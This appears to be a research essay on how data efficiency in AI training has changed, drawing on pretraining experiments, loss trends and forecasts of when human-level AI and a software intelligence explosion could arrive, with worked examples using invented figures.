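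Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. For each combination, they looked for the best balance between parameters and tokens. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Comparing them by loss would have been unfair, because a model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data.

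| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Model recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Both | About 15-fold | 1.57-fold |

At the largest budget, switching to the 2025 dataset saved over three times as much compute as switching to the 2025 recipe. Making both changes gave a much smaller gain than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. Better datasets still tended to help whichever recipe Patel and Han used. At a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, they could explain 88% of the variation in test scores by adding one fixed amount for the recipe and another for the dataset.

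Which dataset is better depends on the tests used to compare them. Models trained on the Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, program code, court opinions and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Much of the Pile was of little use because the tests use ordinary English prose. Programming or legal tests might have reversed the order.

Data was also never scarce in the experiment. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train on about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText contains. The 12-fold gain therefore comes from the quality and coverage of the text, and doesn't measure how much a developer would gain from having more text.

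### Gains that depend on scale

Patel and Han found a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues found. Over six years, a 1.57-fold yearly gain compounds to 15-fold, while a threefold yearly gain would compound to more than 700-fold. One likely reason for the gap is the small size of Patel and Han's experiment. Vladimir Nesov projects that the largest training run of 2026 will use 400 million times their largest budget.

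Patel and Han think much of the value of better recipes comes from making huge training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long, and many of the best-known improvements address these problems. Those improvements save little in small models that don't have these problems.

Better data may also matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. And a strict filter would leave so little text that a large model might have to train on it dozens of times. Better data could therefore account for a much smaller share of the gains at the companies building the most capable systems.

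The best evidence that gains depend on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They undid improvements one at a time in a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Most of the improvements had saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, gave only a 7.9-fold gain. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, so here too they overlapped.

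They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² operations, gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. With the Chinchilla result and smaller improvements, the total gain is 3,360-fold, much closer to the earlier estimate.

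On this account, developers made two large discoveries and then got more out of them each year by using more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers add mixture-of-experts layers to ever larger transformers, the resulting models' advantage over LSTMs grows exponentially, by 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers of the same scale stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress over time.

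The 352-fold figure was extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would change it greatly. Ho and colleagues had used statistical methods to estimate the transformer's gain at about 7-fold, with an interval from 3 to 46, even for the largest models of the time.

Gundlach and colleagues also left out much of what developers have worked on recently. Their study stops in 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning. They did no experiments on datasets, mixture-of-experts models or ways of splitting text into tokens, and used estimates from other research where they could. For mixture-of-experts models, they assumed the same twofold gain at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a gain could instead grow with scale, from 1.1-fold at 10²⁰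 operations to 4-fold at 10²⁵. If the gains from recent techniques grow this way, experiments the size of Patel and Han's will underestimate them.

However, in one of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons, a modern transformer's advantage over one built in the style of 2017 stayed about the same as the models grew. Patel and Han's recipes include several of the same changes, so their 3.7-fold gain might not grow much with scale either.

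Gundlach and colleagues also cite some evidence from larger runs. Li and colleagues compared web datasets using 10²⁰ to 10²² operations, or 10 to 1,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. Most of the older datasets were within threefold of one another in efficiency, but Li and colleagues claimed a 10-fold gain for their own. So better data still helped at these scales, though the largest current runs are far bigger.

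### Better data is not less data

In Patel and Han's experiment, the 12-fold gain came from changing the text while the model recipe stayed the same, much as a student with a better textbook may finish a course sooner without becoming a faster learner.

Better text raises data efficiency by the simplest measure, which is performance per training token. But this measure leaves out the text that developers collected and threw away. Suppose a filter keeps one page in ten, and each token from those pages improves the model as much as three average tokens. The developer can train on a third as many tokens, but has to collect more than three times as much text to get them. Meta chose the pictures for DINOv3 in a similar way.

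Filtering also can't keep improving the data indefinitely. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and each new filter picks more carefully from that limited stock. They did not test synthetic data. They have no particular reason to think it will add little, but if it does, they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall.

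A large contribution from data may be a sign that models still depend heavily on it. People have to find, clean and select good text because models learn too little from bad text. A learner that could ignore bad text by itself would get part of the same benefit without the filtering, which gives some support to the claim that needing less data would bring human-level AI sooner. It doesn't show that anyone has built such a learner.

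Patel and Han's results allow a rough estimate of how much the learner itself improved. When a developer keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. A recipe that needs 3.7 times less compute therefore needs about √3.7, or 1.9, times fewer tokens. Over six years, that is a gain of about 11% a year. The true figure is lower if the newer recipes work best with more tokens per parameter. It could be higher if some of their benefits appear only in large models.

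Results differ in other fields. Data efficiency has clearly risen in reinforcement learning, where researchers count attempts instead of tokens. Ho and colleagues cite Dorner (2021), which found that the experience needed to reach a given score in Atari games and simulated robot tasks halved every 5 to 18 months. Another study they cite found that most algorithmic improvements in image recognition had saved compute rather than data.

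For language models, the small experiments described earlier show that larger savings in data, up to tenfold, are possible if developers use more compute. Leading companies don't publish how many different tokens they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much they use these methods. The public evidence is consistent with data efficiency in pretraining having risen slowly, and much more slowly than compute.

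### The sharp fall in loss in 2026

All of these studies cover models released before 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 in the record that Pachocki published, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

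Cotra and Denain estimate that loss began falling seven times faster in February 2026. That figure depends on how they fit the trend, and other reasonable fits give four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Part of the pattern could come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

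He also worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, which would make later models look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. This would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later speed-up look too large. The new tokens wouldn't explain why loss then fell so quickly among models that came after the change.

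Another objection is that OpenAI tested its models on code, and newer models train on more code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on code, web pages and other text, all written after the models' training data ended. Models with low loss on one kind of text generally had low loss on the others. If the same is true of OpenAI's models, the fall in their loss isn't due only to training on more code.

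If the fall is real, the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after delays in pretraining, and gw treats this as the default explanation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The pace changed at almost the same time. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining followed five to six months later, which leaves enough time for another large run of three to four months.

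We can check whether more compute would have been enough. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, and the best balance of parameters and tokens, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.178. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its loss is unavoidable, but suppose the figure is 0.6. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 then cuts the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.2, which takes

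(0.3/0.2)^(1/0.178) ≈ 10 times the compute.

If the unavoidable loss is 0.5, the same fall takes about 5 times the compute. The industry's compute usually grows fivefold a year, so a company that had missed two years of growth could catch up with a 25-fold increase. The calculation is rough because its constants come from web text rather than code, but it shows that OpenAI could have produced a fall this large without improving data efficiency.

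The loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic fits this explanation fairly well. In an update to their analysis, METR's researchers wrote that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that the researchers think part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. If a new data-saving method had spread through the industry, we might expect a clear break at both companies. But the two companies used different test data, so we can compare only the shapes of the curves.

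A faster fall in loss also doesn't mean AI became more capable at the same rate. Two indexes that combine results from many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change of pace at that point. In a December 5 note described by Techkoll, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a reason. Models differ in how well they use extra tokens to work out an answer, and getting better at this can raise test scores even if the underlying model predicts text no better. OpenAI's models may have relied more on this skill in some years and more on pretraining in others. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

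Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates that among open models with the same pretraining loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as much as the best open models gained overall. Improvements in pretraining data therefore can't account for all of AI's recent progress.

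This evidence doesn't show that better data efficiency caused the 2026 break. Larger runs, better text, more efficient learning or a mixture of all three could have produced it. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same line as the earlier ones, extra compute would explain their lower loss. If they fell below it, OpenAI's methods or data must have improved. To tell these apart, OpenAI would have to train its old and new recipes on the same text and report how many tokens each needed to reach the same loss.

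## Converting a data saving into years

To turn a data saving into a change of date, a forecaster needs to know how much more data and compute a human-level system would take than today's systems, and how fast the supply of each is growing. If the system has to wait for whichever input arrives last, the wait in years is the larger of

ln(data multiple) / ln(yearly data growth)

and

ln(compute multiple) / ln(yearly compute growth).

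The conversion uses logarithms because growth compounds. For example, a supply that grows fourfold a year is 16 times as large after two years, and ln 16 / ln 4 = 2.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a human-level system needs 30 times today's data and 100 times today's compute. Data grows 1.5-fold a year and compute grows fourfold. It therefore takes ln 30 / ln 1.5 = 8.4 years to get enough data and ln 100 / ln 4 = 3.3 years to get enough compute, so the wait for data determines when the system can be built. The table shows what happens if somebody finds a method that needs a tenth of the data, with either the same compute or 30 times as much. The last three rows repeat the calculation for a system that needs only three times today's data.

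| Data needed | Method | Years to enough data | Years to enough compute | System arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | Today's | 8.4 | 3.3 | 8.4 years |
| 30 times | Tenfold saving, free | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 years |
| 30 times | Tenfold saving, 30 times the compute | 2.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 years |
| 3 times | Today's | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | Tenfold saving, free | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 years |
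| 3 times | Tenfold saving, 30 times the compute | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 years |

So the free method brings the system five years sooner in the first case and doesn't change the date in the second. The costly method brings it 2.6 years sooner in the first case and delays it by 2.5 years in the second, although a sensible developer would avoid the delay by keeping today's method.

Each halving of the data needed brings the date 1.7 years closer, until compute replaces data as the limiting input. In the first case, a free hundredfold saving would gain no more time than a free tenfold one, because the chips still wouldn't be ready for 3.3 years.

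When data is very scarce, a data saving can help even if it requires much more compute. In the first case, a tenfold saving would help as long as it took less than about 1,100 times the compute. Q Labs' tenfold saving took between 12 and 430 times the compute, depending on the choice of comparison. The system would arrive after 5.1 years at 12 times the compute and after 7.7 years at 430 times, which is only eight months sooner than without the saving.

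### What the calculation leaves out

In practice, developers can choose a smaller data saving that needs less extra compute. Suppose a milder version of the compute-heavy method needs a quarter of the data and eight times the compute. In the first case, enough data would then be available after 5.0 years and enough compute after 4.8, so the system would arrive after 5.0 years, sooner than with the full tenfold saving. The system usually arrives earliest when enough data and enough compute become available at about the same time.

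The calculation also assumes that the new method already exists. In the first case, researchers could spend three years finding the free method without delaying the system, since the developer would be waiting for chips anyway. If finding it took six years, the system would arrive after six years. The same researchers could instead have worked on halving the compute a system needs. Success would bring the date half a year closer if compute is the limit, but would not change it if data is the limit.

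The growth rates can also change. If a developer's compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, matching the rate Epoch AI finds for chip sales, the method that needs more compute would take 8.7 years in the first case, longer than the 8.4 years expected with today's methods. Improvements in learning would shorten the time. A rough estimate from Patel and Han's experiment is that each token became worth about 11% more every year. If that continued, the supply of data would in effect grow 1.67-fold a year, and today's line of methods would get there in 6.7 years.

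The first column of the table is the most uncertain. Nobody knows whether a human-level system needs three times as much data as today's systems or 30 times as much, and the answer surely differs between kinds of work, such as programming and plumbing.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, included data in her 2020 "biological anchors" forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a network on the scale of the human brain, allowed for improving algorithms, and worked out when developers would have that much compute. The report's median date was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

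The need for data enters through what Cotra calls the effective horizon length. This is the average amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. For predicting text, a single word is enough. For running a business, it might take months. The total experience needed for training is

experience = *H* × *K* × *P*

where *P* is the number of parameters, *K* is the number of samples needed per parameter, and *H* is the horizon, measured in seconds as the model experiences them.

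Suppose a network has 100 trillion parameters and needs one sample for each (an invented figure). If the horizon is one second, each sample takes one second of experience, so the network needs 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years. A horizon of one hour requires 3,600 times as much experience, about 11 billion years. The network has to process all of it, so the compute also rises 3,600-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the longer horizon delays human-level AI by 5.9 years.

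GPT-3 illustrates the same effect at a smaller scale. It could handle 2,048 tokens at a time and was trained on 300 billion. For a task that gave feedback only once every 2,048 tokens, that training data would amount to about 146 million examples.

This framework assumes that needing less data brings human-level AI sooner, because it treats any data saving as a compute saving. Cutting *K* by a factor of ten cuts the required compute by the same factor, which brings the date 1.7 years closer if compute grows fourfold a year. The formula doesn't include a separate limit on how much experience developers can collect, or any extra compute for methods that learn more from each sample. It therefore can't produce either extreme in the earlier table, where a tenfold data saving that needed no extra compute brought the date forward by five years or not at all.

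The choice of horizon matters a great deal, but so do the other settings. When Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at AI Futures Project, put all the weight on short horizons in his version of Cotra's model, he got a median of 2031. Another forecaster made the same change to a different version and got 2041.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Kokotajlo objected to arguments like Bouchard's, that human-level AI must be far off because nobody knows how to match the brain's data efficiency. He made an analogy with powered flight, which could have been predicted fairly well by comparing the power-to-weight ratio of engines with that of birds. Nobody understood how birds stay up so long without flapping, but a forecaster who concluded from this that aeroplanes were far off would have been wrong.

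Supporters of the argument would have to show that human-level AI needs human-like data efficiency, and that this efficiency won't arrive soon after everything else is in place. Kokotajlo doubted both claims.

But he later noticed a point in his opponents' favour. A network that learns inefficiently takes more compute to train. So even if data efficiency isn't necessary for human-level AI in the long run, it probably is necessary for reaching it soon, because the supply of compute won't have time to grow. This is the compute half of the date calculation, and it makes data efficiency most valuable to those who expect human-level AI soonest.

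The strength of this point depends on how much compute has grown in the meantime. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which over five years is about a 3,000-fold increase. Developers can therefore train a system that learns far less efficiently than any they could have trained in 2020.

Kokotajlo also expected developers to avoid long horizons by doing most of the training on short ones, then adapting the model to long tasks at the end. They did roughly that, pretraining models on text and then using reinforcement learning. But training still involves long horizons. By Ord's figures, a model working on a long software task may write a million tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, and developers want AI to take on even longer projects.

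### Forecasts from measured progress

More recent forecasters mostly use trends in what AI can do instead of comparisons with the brain. AI Futures Project's model starts from METR's "time horizon", the length of programming task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizon to estimate how much *effective compute* (training compute multiplied by improvements in software) is needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.

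The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. The model then simulates AI improving itself. Progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments, and ideas get harder to find.

The AI Futures Project doesn't model data separately. It assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so data is never the bottleneck. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks that including data would make the forecast slightly later, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data. He moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data shortages and unknown flaws in the model, but he didn't say how much of the 18 months was due to data.

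Other assumptions matter more. Kokotajlo's version assumes time horizons grow faster than exponentially. If they grew only exponentially, an Automated Coder would arrive five years later, in 2034.

Kokotajlo gave little weight to most supposed limits of deep learning but thought continual learning on the job and data efficiency were plausible ones. He wouldn't have been very surprised if progress so far had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level, or if human-level data efficiency were just a few years away. He wasn't sure that automating AI research required either continual learning or data efficiency. A company could train on far more varied practice tasks, and its models could learn from the experience of every deployed copy, which might make up for learning little from each.

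The dates have moved closer since then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It lists four reasons, all concerning METR's measurements and how to read them. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways to estimate the compute required, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

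Forecasts of this kind reflect a data shortage only after it has affected progress. If a lack of good examples slowed AI in 2025, the trend already includes the slower growth, but it doesn't include the effect of a shortage that begins in 2027.

### Human-level research first, data efficiency second

Forethought treats data more carefully by splitting the future into three phases. In the first, companies scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI very rapidly inside data centres. In the third, AI learns thousands of other jobs across the economy.

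The need for data might significantly delay the first phase. It would also slow the second, though Forethought would be surprised if it made that phase take more than twice as long. By the third phase, AI researchers would have found methods for learning real jobs from as little data as people need, or less, so the remaining delay would be the time needed to collect that data.

If this is right, AI would reach human level at research while still learning inefficiently, then use its speed and many copies to discover more efficient ways to learn. Data efficiency would then be partly a result of human-level AI, rather than a cause of it. Kokotajlo also expects new ways of learning to arrive soon after AI speeds up research.

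The order also affects how much a data saving matters today. A saving that removes a bottleneck in AI research would bring all three phases forward. A saving that helps only with a task like learning to repair boilers might save little time, because automated researchers would have found an equivalent by the time anyone needed it. But this holds only if the second phase is fast. If it took 20 years, a method for learning boiler repair from a few examples would be very useful in the meantime.

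This order depends on the definition of human-level AI. AI Impacts' surveys define it as AI that can do "every task". AI would probably still need to learn efficiently before reaching that level, but AI itself might do most of the research into how.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Forethought's worry about the first phase is that reinforcement learning still generalises fairly poorly. If practice on one research task doesn't help much with the next, a company would have to create training data separately for most parts of a researcher's work, by recording screens or building practice tasks.

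The best evidence on whether this is happening comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. In other words, the company seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively estimated that help from AI explained about 80% of the current acceleration.

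The researchers also found no bottleneck in data or compute. This counts against the view that current AI must become more data-efficient before it can speed up research. Anthropic doubled its pace with models that, as far as outsiders can tell, still learn far less from each example than people do.

Outsiders can't easily judge how far the finding applies, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

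Developers can also generate data most easily for well-specified tasks. Forethought was mainly concerned about research taste, which such tasks mostly don't measure. METR's researchers understood that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's staff described signs that it soon might.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be helping each researcher. She took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her reasoning has four steps:

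1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times.
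3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes ever more labour.
4. After several months, the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. The agreement with Cotra's figure is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because people aren't good at estimating how much faster a tool has made them, and Cotra stresses that her figure could be well off.

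Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments. METR had ruled out growth in training compute, which is a separate matter. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

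Neither formula includes data. Leaving it out is reasonable for experiments, because researchers can test a hundred ideas on the same dataset, but less so if the ideas that work are better datasets, as many seem to have been in Patel and Han's study.

Faster research would also shorten the wait. If AI doubled the pace at which learning methods improve, each token would become worth 23% more every year instead of 11%. In the case where data was scarcest, the wait would then fall from 6.7 years to 5.5. METR's finding doesn't show that this is happening, because METR measured overall capability, not data efficiency.

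### When progress keeps accelerating

Forethought expects data shortages to lengthen each step of the second phase by about the same proportion. Suppose that, without shortages, the first generation of AI took 12 months to develop and each later one took two thirds as long as the one before. The table compares this case with two kinds of handicap, again using invented figures.

| Generation | No data problem | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap grows by half each time |
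|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 5.3 months | 18 months |

Forethought's conclusion depends on the handicap staying roughly constant, because a growing handicap can cancel the acceleration instead of just delaying every generation. Forethought gives arguments that the handicap will stay roughly constant but has not measured it.

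The handicap arises partly because AI would run out of human examples to copy. Developers now improve data by methods such as filtering text and paying experts, all of which draw on skill that people already have. An AI that is better than any person would have to create better examples than any it had seen, for instance by thinking about a problem at length and then training on the result. AlphaZero did something like this with search, but the rules of chess determined who won. AI research has no such rules, though experiments do give results that AI can check.

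Forethought points out that the data in many fields is already close to the level of top experts, and progress in those fields may not have slowed. If it hasn't, the effect is probably small.

A larger threat to the acceleration is that some improvements in algorithms pay off only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers. Forethought classes this as a shortage of compute. Progress accelerates only if a number called *r* is above 1. If progress would be half as fast without growing compute, *r* falls by half, so a value of 1.5 would become 0.75. Forethought accepts that this could plausibly prevent an explosion.

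AI Futures Project was less confident of acceleration, even before adding a separate data handicap. In the median case of its December 2025 model, if only better research judgment increased AI's contribution to research, each doubling of that contribution would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings sped up in 38% of simulations. The full model also includes growing compute, which makes progress faster.

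### Techniques without textbooks

The other source of the handicap is what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Today's AI has learned a lot about transformers from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material about it. A model that matched human researchers at working with transformers could then fall behind them when working with the technique it invented.

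Adding a paper about the new technique to the training data wouldn't be enough, because a learner that needs many examples can't master an idea from one description. The AI would have to generate a lot of varied material showing the technique in use. Yang and colleagues' synthetic documents suggest that models can do some of this, but those documents drew on 50 billion tokens of real text, and almost none would exist for a new technique.

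AI can also learn about a technique from information in its prompt, without any training. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows how well leading models can now work out unfamiliar rules from a few dozen actions. Research ideas are more complicated than a small grid game, and finding out how they behave can take weeks of experiments. But a model that can take good notes on its own experiments relies less on textbook explanations than models did in 2024.

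Forethought's argument is partly circular. Ending the tax would take a new way of learning, which is the kind of invention the tax makes hard to understand and build on. Forethought replies that companies can try several routes, including better synthetic data and longer memory within a task, and that only some combination of these needs to work. Improvements could also come gradually, each making the next new technique a little easier to learn.

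### From digital tasks to physical ones

In the third phase, AI would have to apply its new learning methods to jobs quite unlike the ones it developed them on. Forethought argues that learning methods transfer well between fields, as AlphaZero's did from chess to Go, although trained networks do not. Engineers designed the transformer for language, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people can use the human brain for string theory, although it evolved for life on the savanna.

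Two of these three examples are weaker evidence than Forethought's argument requires. AlphaZero's method carried over between board games because all of them have exact rules that a program can simulate. The transformer worked in very different fields, but it generally needed a large dataset in each. It is evidence that a way of learning can transfer, but not that the ability to learn *from little data* would transfer with it. Only the human brain clearly shows that this ability can transfer too.

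Forethought's proposed test would address this. Researchers would develop a method on programming and mathematics, then see whether it also learns quickly in very different digital settings, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. If it did, they could expect it to work on physical tasks too. They could also try it on a few real tasks and revise it, whereas people can learn string theory even though evolution never tested or revised human learning on it.

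Physical tasks still differ from digital ones in speed and feedback. A digital task can usually restart in seconds, and a program can often check whether it succeeded. A household robot is more likely than a code-writing program to get no reward to learn from, as probably happened to EfficientZero V2 on the Atari game Freeway. Each physical test of a new method also takes as long as the task itself. These problems wouldn't prevent transfer, but they could make the third phase much slower than the second.

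### When firms keep their data

The data for many jobs belongs to companies that may not want to share it. If a bank hands over records of how its best analysts work, its competitors could soon be using the resulting AI. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses now win customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought expects money to overcome most of this reluctance. An AI company could pay the bank more than its expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, and still make a profit. Or it could train a version of its AI that only the bank may use. Once one firm in a competitive industry had made such a deal, the others would find it hard to refuse. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

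Exclusive deals slow data collection, because each AI learns from only one firm. Suppose a job takes 300 years of recorded work to learn, and a firm has 50 people doing it. The firm alone would need six years to record enough, while 20 such firms together would need less than four months. If a better method cut the requirement to ten years of recorded work, the single firm would need only about ten weeks. So in this example the better method saves nearly six years if firms keep their data to themselves, but less than four months if they pool it.

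Some owners may refuse any offer, because they like running their business or hope to charge more later. Employees may resist recording the work that will replace them, and customers may not trust an AI company with their records. Forethought limits its one-year guess to competitive industries, which leaves out much of government and firms without serious rivals.
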